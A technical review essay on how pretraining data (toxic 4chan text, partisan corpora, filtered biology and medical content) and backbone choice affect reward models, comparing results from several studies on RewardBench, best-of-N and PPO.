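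To measure recognition, Li and colleagues took 8,960 texts from ToxiGen that people had rated for toxicity and fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan than with none, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The interval is probably narrow more because of the number of heads than the number of pretraining runs, so it is weak evidence of how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The average gain is small for such a large change to the corpus, but the number of highly accurate heads grew more noticeably. They also showed the models four examples and asked them directly whether a text was toxic. Accuracy rose with the share of 4chan throughout the range.

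Their proposed explanation is that a network with more features to represent than dimensions must let some of the features overlap, and that rare features get the worst of it. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of length one that represents feature *i*, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i^{\top} v_j|$$

They tested this on a tiny transformer with 12 features and a hidden state of four numbers. When one group of features was rare in the training data, it was much more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell towards theirs as the researchers added examples. In a reward head, entanglement would mean that penalising one feature also penalises others. If the directions for "abusive" and "informal" have an overlap of 0.8, a head that penalises "abusive" by one point per unit also penalises "informal" by 0.8, so friendly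 slang loses reward along with insults. Nobody has shown that filtering a corpus causes this in a reward model, but the arithmetic follows from how the head works.

Li and colleagues then tried three ways to make the models less toxic. The first, steering, shifts the output of the 30 most relevant heads along the directions found with the probes. The second was supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

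| Treatment | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The comparison is fairest for weak steering, which left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss more (from 2.62 to 3.23, against 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model), so some of its advantage there came with worse text prediction. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, even though the models kept getting better at detecting it. The best corpus for detecting toxicity may therefore differ from the best one for suppressing it.

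Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, which complicates the comparison because the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text in total. 4chan also differs from C4 in ways other than toxicity, such as its slang, short posts and arguments between strangers, and any of these might help a model judge the texts in ToxiGen.

A developer can also keep harmful subjects in the corpus but rewrite how the text treats them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They used a language model to rewrite harmful pages so that the text explained the danger, and turned the worst pages into conversations that included a refusal. In some runs, they also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60%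 of training, or not at all. The earlier they introduced it, the better a linear probe on the final layer separated safe from unsafe web pages, especially with the warning markers.

A reward head reads from the final layer, so this result is more directly relevant than Li and colleagues' probes on attention heads. But starting earlier also meant training on more of the rewritten material overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The markers are also effectively labels, which the model learned to predict along with the rest of the text. Training on them resembles teaching the backbone part of the reward model's job in advance, so the result shows less about what the backbone would learn from ordinary text.

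Probes for harmful text warrant some caution in any case. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that kept flagging prompts after the researchers replaced the harmful part with something innocent, as in "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy on these cleaned prompts was as low as 8%.

### Partisan text and uneven errors

Toxic text changes how well a classifier does overall, while politically slanted text seems to have more effect on which cases it gets wrong. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit, after removing posts that looked hateful. They then fine-tuned each version on the same labelled data to detect hate speech and misinformation, so the versions differed only in the extra pretraining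 text.

Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly moved. On one dataset, the four partisan versions scored between 88.3% and 88.8%, and the original RoBERTa 88.7%. The differences were larger for particular targets:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
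| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |

Both left-leaning versions did better at recognising hate speech against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Feng and colleagues describe the right-leaning versions as better at recognising hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. The scores only partly support this, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored lowest of all on hate speech against men. Most of these gaps are one or two points.

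The corpus had a clearer effect on misinformation detection. The original RoBERTa was 88.8% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit and 88.6% for the one trained on left-leaning news. The left-leaning versions caught more false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning ones such as CNN. The right-leaning versions did the reverse. In one example, both left-leaning versions missed a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan, which both right-leaning versions caught.

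These differences persisted after training on more than 20,000 labelled examples. Combining the partisan versions into one classifier raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, above any single version, which is consistent with the versions making different mistakes. But combining classifiers often improves accuracy even when they all learned from the same text. The experiment also added a slanted corpus at the end of pretraining, where it may have more influence than if it had been mixed in from the start.

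A reward model whose backbone had a similar slant could have an ordinary benchmark score and still penalize one side's errors less than the other's. An overall average would hide this, so someone would have to break the results down by the source or target of the claims.

### Removing a subject

Filters can also target knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents containing terms related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

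They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, genetics and laboratory methods used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, so the team made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version and showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

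The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning the missing subject later, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge. However, the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one.

A general preference dataset such as Skywork's has perhaps 80 million tokens across all subjects. Its biology content would be only a tiny fraction of the amount that failed to restore the models' knowledge, so a reward model seems very unlikely to regain knowledge of a filtered subject through preference training on such a dataset.

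Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested what a backbone can still recognise about a subject left out of its pretraining data. They pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages with medical text removed, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

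Yet a linear probe could still separate medical tokens from others almost as well as it could in an unfiltered model, and the remaining gap shrank as the models grew. Probes were much worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. That is enough to recognise medicine, because all of it is unfamiliar, but it doesn't help with distinctions within medicine.

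This matters for reward models because comparing two answers to a medical question requires making distinctions within medicine. The backbone would recognize both answers as medical but have little basis for choosing the right one. A developer who checked only whether the reward model could identify medical prompts would miss the problem.

Adding specialist text to a corpus had much less effect than removing it all. Rathi and Radford built their medical filter from pairs of small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, with a linear probe on top. When they replaced half of the general educational corpus with medical papers from PubMed, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.830 to 0.834 on validation data and from 0.880 to 0.877 on the test set. Nearly doubling the size of the models helped more, raising the scores to 0.844 and 0.885.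 Rathi and Radford conclude that specialist pretraining makes the relevant features more salient, but this comparison hardly supports that. The educational pages already contained a fair amount of medicine, and perhaps a backbone needs only a limited amount to recognise the subject. They also tested the probe only on whether a token was medical, so PubMed may have helped with finer distinctions that they didn't measure.

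### How far this applies to reward models

The closest thing to a reward model in these experiments is Li and colleagues' use of DPO, which trains an implicit reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They varied the pretraining corpus and used the same preference data, UltraFeedback, each time. The corpus clearly affected how toxic the model's own writing was, but they did not report how well the implicit reward ranked toxic and harmless answers. The improvement might have come from better ranking or from a model that was easier to change.

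Longpre and colleagues' classifiers give more direct evidence about ranking, though in one respect they may understate the problem. Each was trained specifically to recognise toxicity for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. A reward model trained for one pass over 80,000 general preference pairs gets far less training on any one quality. If that much dedicated training left a gap between the backbones, ordinary preference training might leave a wider one.

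On the other hand, a reward model often has an easier task. Many safety pairs contrast a refusal with an answer that goes along with a harmful request. A reward model could learn to spot the wording of a refusal without knowing much about abuse, and so do well on these pairs even if its backbone was pretrained on heavily filtered data. It would do worse on harder pairs, such as two polite answers of which one repeats a stereotype, or two answers to a harmless question that mentions a slur.

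These results are harder to extrapolate to larger models because the models tested have at most 6.9 billion parameters and trained on at most 600 billion tokens, about a tenth of the main Olmo 3 mix. Some effects grow with model size. Longpre and colleagues found that the age of the corpus mattered at 1.5 billion parameters but hardly at all at 20 million, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more medical ability from larger models. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in recognising medicine as a subject shrank with size. A larger filtered backbone could therefore be better than a smaller one at noticing the filtered subject, but further behind an unfiltered backbone at judging answers about it.

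It is also unclear from these experiments whether recognition depends on the share of relevant text or on the total amount. Li and colleagues' most toxic mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan. If only 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens were abusive, that would be 5.9 billion tokens. If the total amount matters, an ordinary web corpus with a light filter may contain enough abuse for a backbone to learn to recognize it. But if the share matters, because common features crowd out rare ones, a huge corpus would not make up for a low share.

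Filtering pretraining data may well affect facts and general concepts differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so filtering out those documents removes the knowledge, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. The same reasoning would apply to what a reward model can recognise. Its backbone can learn what an insult is from novels, news reports and complaints about insults, but it can't work out the result of a virology experiment from unrelated text. I therefore expect filtering to weaken a reward model's judgement of specialist facts much more than its judgement of tone.

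### What filtering costs the developer

Developers often want a policy that rarely writes abusive text or explains how to make a weapon, and a reward model that recognises both. These goals can conflict when the two models share a backbone. The strict filter on C4 halved toxic generation but increased the share of wrongly ranked pairs on the hardest test by half. Post-training can also reduce toxic generation, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it did so more effectively when the pretraining corpus had included some abusive text. For toxicity, a developer who plans to use the same backbone for both models therefore has reason to filter lightly and rely on post-training to reduce toxic generation further.

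Heavy filtering may have other drawbacks. Among Sam and colleagues' base models, the one that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. It also correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 12.7% for the model that saw the rewritten harmful material from the start. Scores on most other benchmarks differed much less.

However, the policy and the reward model don't need the same backbone. A developer could filter the policy's corpus strictly and start the reward model from an unfiltered one, since users never read a standard reward model's output. A second pretraining run is expensive, but continued pretraining costs much less, and Feng and colleagues' results show that it can change what a classifier catches. Makers of hate speech detectors already do this. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes HateBERT,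 a version of BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

The choice between a filtered and an unfiltered backbone is harder for dangerous knowledge. A reward model with a filtered backbone could probably learn to favour refusals across a whole subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But a filtered reward model could teach little beyond blanket refusal. To reward a safe and correct answer about vaccines over a dangerous or mistaken one, it would need to get the missing knowledge from somewhere, perhaps from a reference passage in the prompt. An unfiltered reward model would have that knowledge,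 but its weights would then contain what the developer had removed from the policy, and releasing them openly would defeat the purpose of the filtering.

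## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different backbones

Researchers can also train reward models from different existing backbones on the same preference data and compare which pairs each model ranks correctly. These comparisons test real reward models, which the data ablations mostly did not. But the backbones differ in architecture and post-training as well as in pretraining corpus, and only their developers know how the corpora differ. The comparisons can therefore show how much the backbone matters and for which qualities, but researchers can only infer whether the corpus is responsible.

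### Forty backbones and one preference dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, made by ten developers. From each backbone they trained one Bradley–Terry model and one that predicts HelpSteer2's five attribute scores, trying ten learning rates for each. They sorted the backbones into three size groups and used a Llama 3 model, the usual choice, as the baseline in each group. The table shows the best RewardBench score in each group.

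| Parameters | Bradley–Terry: best backbone | Bradley–Terry: Llama | Attribute scores: best backbone | Attribute scores: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 |
| Over 6 billion | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 |

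The paper reports a gain of up to 14%, which is in percentage points and matches the gap between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. That comparison favors Gemma, which has twice as many parameters. But Qwen2.5 3B outperformed a slightly larger Llama model by almost as much.

The training method greatly changed the ranking. Falcon3 10B came third of the 40 with attribute scores but tied for 33rd with the Bradley–Terry loss, while Phi-3 Small rose from 30th with attribute scores to second with Bradley–Terry. Even chat accuracy, which was nearly uniform among the attribute models, ranged from 51% to 91% among the Bradley–Terry ones. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. The backbone is the same whichever method is used, so one poor score is weak evidence about its pretraining. The advantage of Gemma 2 and of all but the smallest Qwen2.5 model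 is more credible because it appeared with both methods.

Wrong labels in the benchmark don't seem to explain the gaps. The team took 50 test pairs that its ten best models often got wrong and had three annotators judge each one. The majority judgment matched the benchmark's label on 98% of the pairs.

### Predicting which backbone will do well

Testing the 40 backbones took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so it would help to know in advance which ones to try. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with their backbones' results on about 33 ordinary benchmarks. Many correlations were 0.8 or higher. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples written to fool language models.

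Part of any such correlation reflects size, because a model with 9 billion parameters beats one with half a billion at almost everything. Picking out the few best backbones is harder, and the top five backbones on a single benchmark overlapped only partly with the top five reward models. The researchers therefore fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that can set the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. It kept five predictors: two programming benchmarks, a test of following precise instructions, the toxicity test ToxiGen, and the number of parameters. The number of pretraining tokens was also a candidate but got no weight. Using the five together improved the overlap by 18% on average for lists of the top five to ten. The researchers fitted the final regression to all 40 models and apparently ranked those same models with it, so the gain on new backbones would probably be smaller.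 The 40 models are also not independent, since 11 are Qwen models.

All four benchmarks measure what a backbone can do after every stage of training. To get at pretraining alone, Ahrabian and colleagues tried to estimate what each corpus had contained. They sampled 200,000 documents from each of five parts of SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus: GitHub, books, scientific preprints, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each document *D* they calculated the average log-probability that a model gave to its first tokens, up to 2,048 of them:

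$$S(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A model should predict text better after training on it. Adding the five average scores to the regression cut its mean error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

The score depends on more than corpus composition, so this result only suggests that corpus composition affects reward modelling. A stronger model predicts most text better, including text outside its training data. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also affects the score. Suppose two models both give a page a total log-probability of −600, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 250. Dividing by the number of tokens gives scores of −2.0 and −2.4. The second model's lower score suggests that less of the page was in its training data, although both models predict the page equally well.

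Some kinds of text are also easier to predict. The researchers used a model called Crystal as their reference because it had trained on all of SlimPajama exactly once, but even Crystal's scores differed between the five sources. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that similar documents appeared in the web pages they had left out, but differences in predictability could have the same effect.

The small number of families is also a problem. The team could score only some of the models, and it reused the largest member's scores for smaller members of a family trained on the same number of tokens. The paper plots seven models, and with only about seven distinct profiles, five extra coefficients could reproduce most of the differences between families whatever the scores measured. The regression might capture little more than the fact that Qwen models do well. The paper also doesn't state that the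 team measured the lower error on models held out of the fit.

Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5 had scores more like one another's than like those of other model families. Ahrabian and colleagues take this as a sign that successive generations share much of their pretraining data. That is plausible, but the three generations also share much of their design. A better test would measure log-probability per character and compare each model's score on a domain such as code with its own average. This would remove much of the effect of general ability.

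### Separating pretraining from post-training

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their RewardBench 2 study, some of them from backbones that had no post-training. The next table gives RewardBench 2 scores for reward models trained on the same mixture of preference data. Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Its developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and released a checkpoint from each stage.

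| Backbone | Mathematics | Factuality | Safety | Focus | Ties | Precise instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 61.2 | 72.0 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 36.2 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned | 57.9 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 38.8 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.8 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 38.8 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 40.0 | 68.7 |
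| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 44.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.3 | 69.9 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 73.3 |

The untuned Qwen backbone led Llama by 7.1 points (13 prompts) on mathematics and trailed it by 2.1 points (10 prompts) on factuality. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard errors of these gaps are about 5 and 3 points, so the factuality gap could easily be chance and the mathematics gap is not conclusive by itself.

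The mathematics gap grew to 9.9 points when both backbones were instruction-tuned. Ahrabian and colleagues' attribute models show a similar pattern on RewardBench's reasoning category, which is about two-thirds code and one-third mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B scored 90.7, compared with 84.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B scored 85.3, compared with 59.3 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Meta's instruction tuning barely changed the mathematics score, from 61.2 to 61.7, but it raised scores for safety by 6.9 points, focus by 7.5 and ties by 22.3. Alibaba's tuning of Qwen also helped most with ties, but it lowered safety by 3.3 points. The difference between the two families' averages shrank from 3.3 points to 0.5. Post-training therefore seems to account for much of these reward models' strength in safety and focus, while Qwen's lead in mathematics was already present in the pretrained weights.

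In mathematics, the reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, above two built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which scored 69.9 and 67.8. The smaller of these leads is only three prompts, but the Qwen backbone has a tenth of the parameters. On factuality, the two Llama-based models were well ahead, scoring 81.3 and 80.8 against 74.7. Size may have helped more there because a larger model can store more rare facts from the same text.

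Qwen's lead may come from mathematical text in its corpus, but Alibaba has not published the mixture. Qwen2.5 also trained on more data than Llama 3.1, 18 trillion tokens compared with 15 trillion. And backbones described as "pretrained only" may still have trained on instructions and worked problems during midtraining, as Olmo 3 did.

The two studies disagree about the later stages of post-training. Ahrabian and colleagues' attribute models scored 72.9 on RewardBench when built on the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, 84.2 on the fine-tuned Tulu, 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning fell the most of the four categories in the stages after fine-tuning, from 85.8 to 78.5. In Malik and colleagues' results, the average hardly changed after fine-tuning, as factuality rose while safety and focus fell. Different preference data, training methods and benchmarks could each explain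 the disagreement. Both studies find that supervised fine-tuning improves a backbone. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, it added 11.3 points with pretraining held fixed, more than twice the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and the best rival of similar size, so developers who compare chat models are largely comparing their post-training.

### Where the preference data matters more

Malik and colleagues also varied the preference data, using either Skywork's 80,000 pairs or the Tulu mixture of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. They trained reward models on each set from five backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters: the three Tulu stages, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table compares the spread across backbones with the average effect of changing the data.

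| Domain | Range across backbones, Tulu data | Range across backbones, Skywork data | Average change from Tulu to Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1–75.4 | 60.2–63.2 | −10.9 |
| Precise instructions | 31.9–45.0 | 31.9–39.4 | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | 61.7–64.5 | 57.9–71.6 | −0.2 |
| Safety | 78.4–86.7 | 83.6–92.0 | +6.8 |
| Focus | 71.3–76.2 | 83.4–93.7 | +15.3 |
| Ties | 49.1–69.1 | 56.0–71.1 | +2.3 |

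Performance on factuality and focus depended more on the preference data than on the backbone. With all five backbones, the Tulu data was better for factuality and the Skywork data was better for focus. For mathematics, precise instructions and ties, the backbone mattered more, and neither dataset was consistently better.

The large effect on factuality is surprising if a reward model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The preference pairs can't have taught Llama enough of the tested facts to account for an 11-point difference. More likely, the Tulu labels trained the reward head to use knowledge the backbone already had, and the Skywork labels left some of it unused. That would fit with what Gekhman and colleagues found, that hidden states hold more factual information than a model's output reveals. These five backbones are also a poor test of the pretraining corpus's effect, because four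 of them share the pretrained weights of Llama 3.1 8B.

Qwen's advantage in mathematics also depended on the training data and the number of passes through it. Qwen led Llama Instruct by 71.6 to 66.7 with the Skywork pairs, but only by 64.5 to 63.9 with the Tulu pairs. The Tulu figure for Qwen comes from two passes, and one pass gave 70.5 in mathematics and almost the same average. (The columns of the table reporting this are mislabelled, but one row also appears elsewhere in the paper with the columns in the right order.) Malik and colleagues reported the best run for each combination of backbone and data, and they searched most widely with the fine-tuned Tulu model, so a gap of a few points between two backbones may come from tuning.

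### The same backbones with more preference data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several backbones on the same 26 million preference pairs, hundreds of times as many as in the original Skywork set. People verified part of the data using search engines and code execution, and language models and earlier reward models filtered the rest. The series used Llama and Qwen3 backbones, and an additional experiment added Gemma and Qwen2.5.

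The table covers three studies that trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues used HelpSteer2, Malik and colleagues used the Tulu and Skywork sets, and Liu and colleagues used 26 million preference pairs.

| Preference data | Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry | RewardBench | 76.1 | 68.7 |
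| HelpSteer2, attribute scores | RewardBench | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| Tulu, 270,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| Skywork, 80,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| Tulu and Skywork together | RewardBench 2 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| 26 million pairs | RewardBench | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| 26 million pairs | RewardBench 2 | 67.2 | 84.1 |

Qwen scores higher in three rows and Llama in four. Neither backbone is consistently better for reward modelling, so a developer who changes the preference data may need to choose the backbone again. The result in the last row may be due to how the data was filtered. Liu and colleagues used their own reward models to decide which pairs to keep, and if those models started from Llama, the remaining labels may be ones that a Llama backbone learns easily.

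The ranking of two Qwen generations has also differed between studies. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Qwen3 reasoning models consistently made worse Bradley–Terry reward models than Qwen2.5 instruction models of the same size. The team suspected that its preference data was a poor fit for Qwen3's reasoning mode. With Liu and colleagues' data, however, Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, while Qwen2.5 7B averaged 75.4.

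Results in particular domains are steadier than the averages. Here are two of the RewardBench 2 domains for Liu and colleagues' main series:

| Backbone | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 77.6 |

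The smallest Qwen model scored higher in mathematics than a Llama model with five times as many parameters, though it was 18 points worse on factuality. From the smallest Qwen3 backbone to the largest, factuality rose by 21.6 points and mathematics by only 5.4. This repeats the pattern in Malik and colleagues' results. The Qwen models here are newer and the preference data are different, but the 183 mathematics prompts are the same. On JudgeBench's smaller set of mathematics pairs, Llama 3.2 3B scored 87.5% and none of the Qwen3 models exceeded 83.9%. Qwen's advantage may therefore be specific to certain kinds of problem.

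At 8 billion parameters, the two families were level in mathematics on RewardBench 2. The same Llama backbone scored 61.7 there when trained on Malik and colleagues' combined data and 77.6 when trained on the 26 million pairs. The two teams' training methods also differed in other ways, but the increase suggests that enough preference data can make up for a weakness in the backbone, at least for a skill that carries over from one problem to the next.

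The benefit of a larger backbone also depends on what the reward model has to judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that larger Qwen2.5 backbones were less affected by the style of a response. But *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), whose system predicts the tastes of individual users, found that replacing Qwen3 0.6B with Qwen3 8B added only 0.7% to accuracy, while training took 5.5 times the resources. Predicting taste may not require much stored knowledge, and the gain may also have been limited because the system trained small added matrices instead of all the backbone's weights. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that judge images as well as text, the InternVL and Qwen-VL families did best on different benchmarks, and InternVL3 improved little between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

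### What else differs between two backbones

None of these studies changes the corpus alone. Several other differences between backbones could explain a gap in reward-model scores.

The effect of post-training is the best documented, because the Tulu releases let researchers vary post-training while keeping the pretrained weights the same. Comparing untuned backbones removes most of this effect, but not the effects of midtraining.

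The amount of pretraining text varies widely between backbones. By Ahrabian and colleagues' figures, Gemma 2 2B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 3B on 9 trillion, yet Gemma made the better reward model with either training method. Over three generations of Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter chat models trained on 4, 7 and 18 trillion tokens, and their attribute models scored 75.2, 81.0 and 86.5. Alibaba also changed the mixture, the architecture and the post-training over the same period, so the extra tokens may not explain the improvement. At half a billion parameters, the scores fell from 62.6 to 61.9 to 59.0 as the token count rose from 2.4 to 12 to 18 trillion.

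Architecture determines the size of the vector the reward head receives and how many layers process the text first. Two models with similar parameter counts can differ in both. The tokeniser affects how a model processes numbers, code and languages other than English, so it could favour one backbone in the same domains where researchers would like to attribute differences to the pretraining data.

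Because developers rarely disclose their corpora, researchers who matched everything else could still conclude only that something in Qwen's training text helped with mathematics, not whether it was textbooks, solved problems, code or text written by other language models.

### Reward models and policies from different lineages

A good benchmark score is useful only if the reward model also helps produce a good policy. Malik and colleagues tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B with 17 different reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks, where it had scored 54.1 before PPO. They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling, choosing among 16 answers per prompt from the same Tulu model. The two right-hand columns average different sets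 of tasks, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu backbones | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from Tulu, trained only on Skywork's prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

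The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers (best-of-N). Yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while PPO with any reward model in the first row improved it by more than 5. One reward model trained on flipped preferences did as well in PPO as the best Llama-based one. Malik and colleagues conclude that for reinforcement learning the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, meaning the same series of training stages. Benchmark scores did predict best-of-N performance well, with the correlation of 0.87 reported earlier.

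This lineage effect is not evidence about pretraining corpora, because Llama Instruct and Tulu both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in post-training. The experiment left out Qwen reward models because PPO is awkward to run when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers. All three mismatched reward models were built on Llama Instruct, so a peculiarity of that backbone could have caused the whole gap.

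It is unclear why the same reward models succeed at best-of-N and fail at PPO. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, whereas PPO updates it, and the policy begins to write answers unlike any in the preference data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this drift and gets better policies by repeatedly correcting the reward model for it. But drift cannot be the whole explanation here, because the Llama and Tulu reward models learned from the same preference pairs. The Llama reward models would also have to generalise worse to the policy's new answers.

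The scale of the scores may also play a part. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by two changes nothing. Reinforcement learning weighs them against the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, unless the training code rescales the scores first. Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with a β of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. That makes it less likely that the penalty was too strong for the Llama reward models, but they did not report a weaker drive towards high scores, which would need a larger β.

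Other experiments found no such penalty for mismatched lineage. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B themselves, then trained each by reinforcement learning with several reward models. Their reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the Llama policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, even though this is nearly the mismatch that failed for Malik and colleagues. It also raised the Qwen policy from 40.0 to 52.3, while a reward model built on Qwen3 4B raised it only to 50.2. The Llama reward model was larger and better on benchmarks, so a more informative comparison is between its leads over the Qwen3 reward model on the two policies, which were 2.7 points on the Llama policy and 2.1 on the Qwen policy. Matching families therefore added about half a point. Style affects scores on chat benchmarks more than on Malik and colleagues'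 tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

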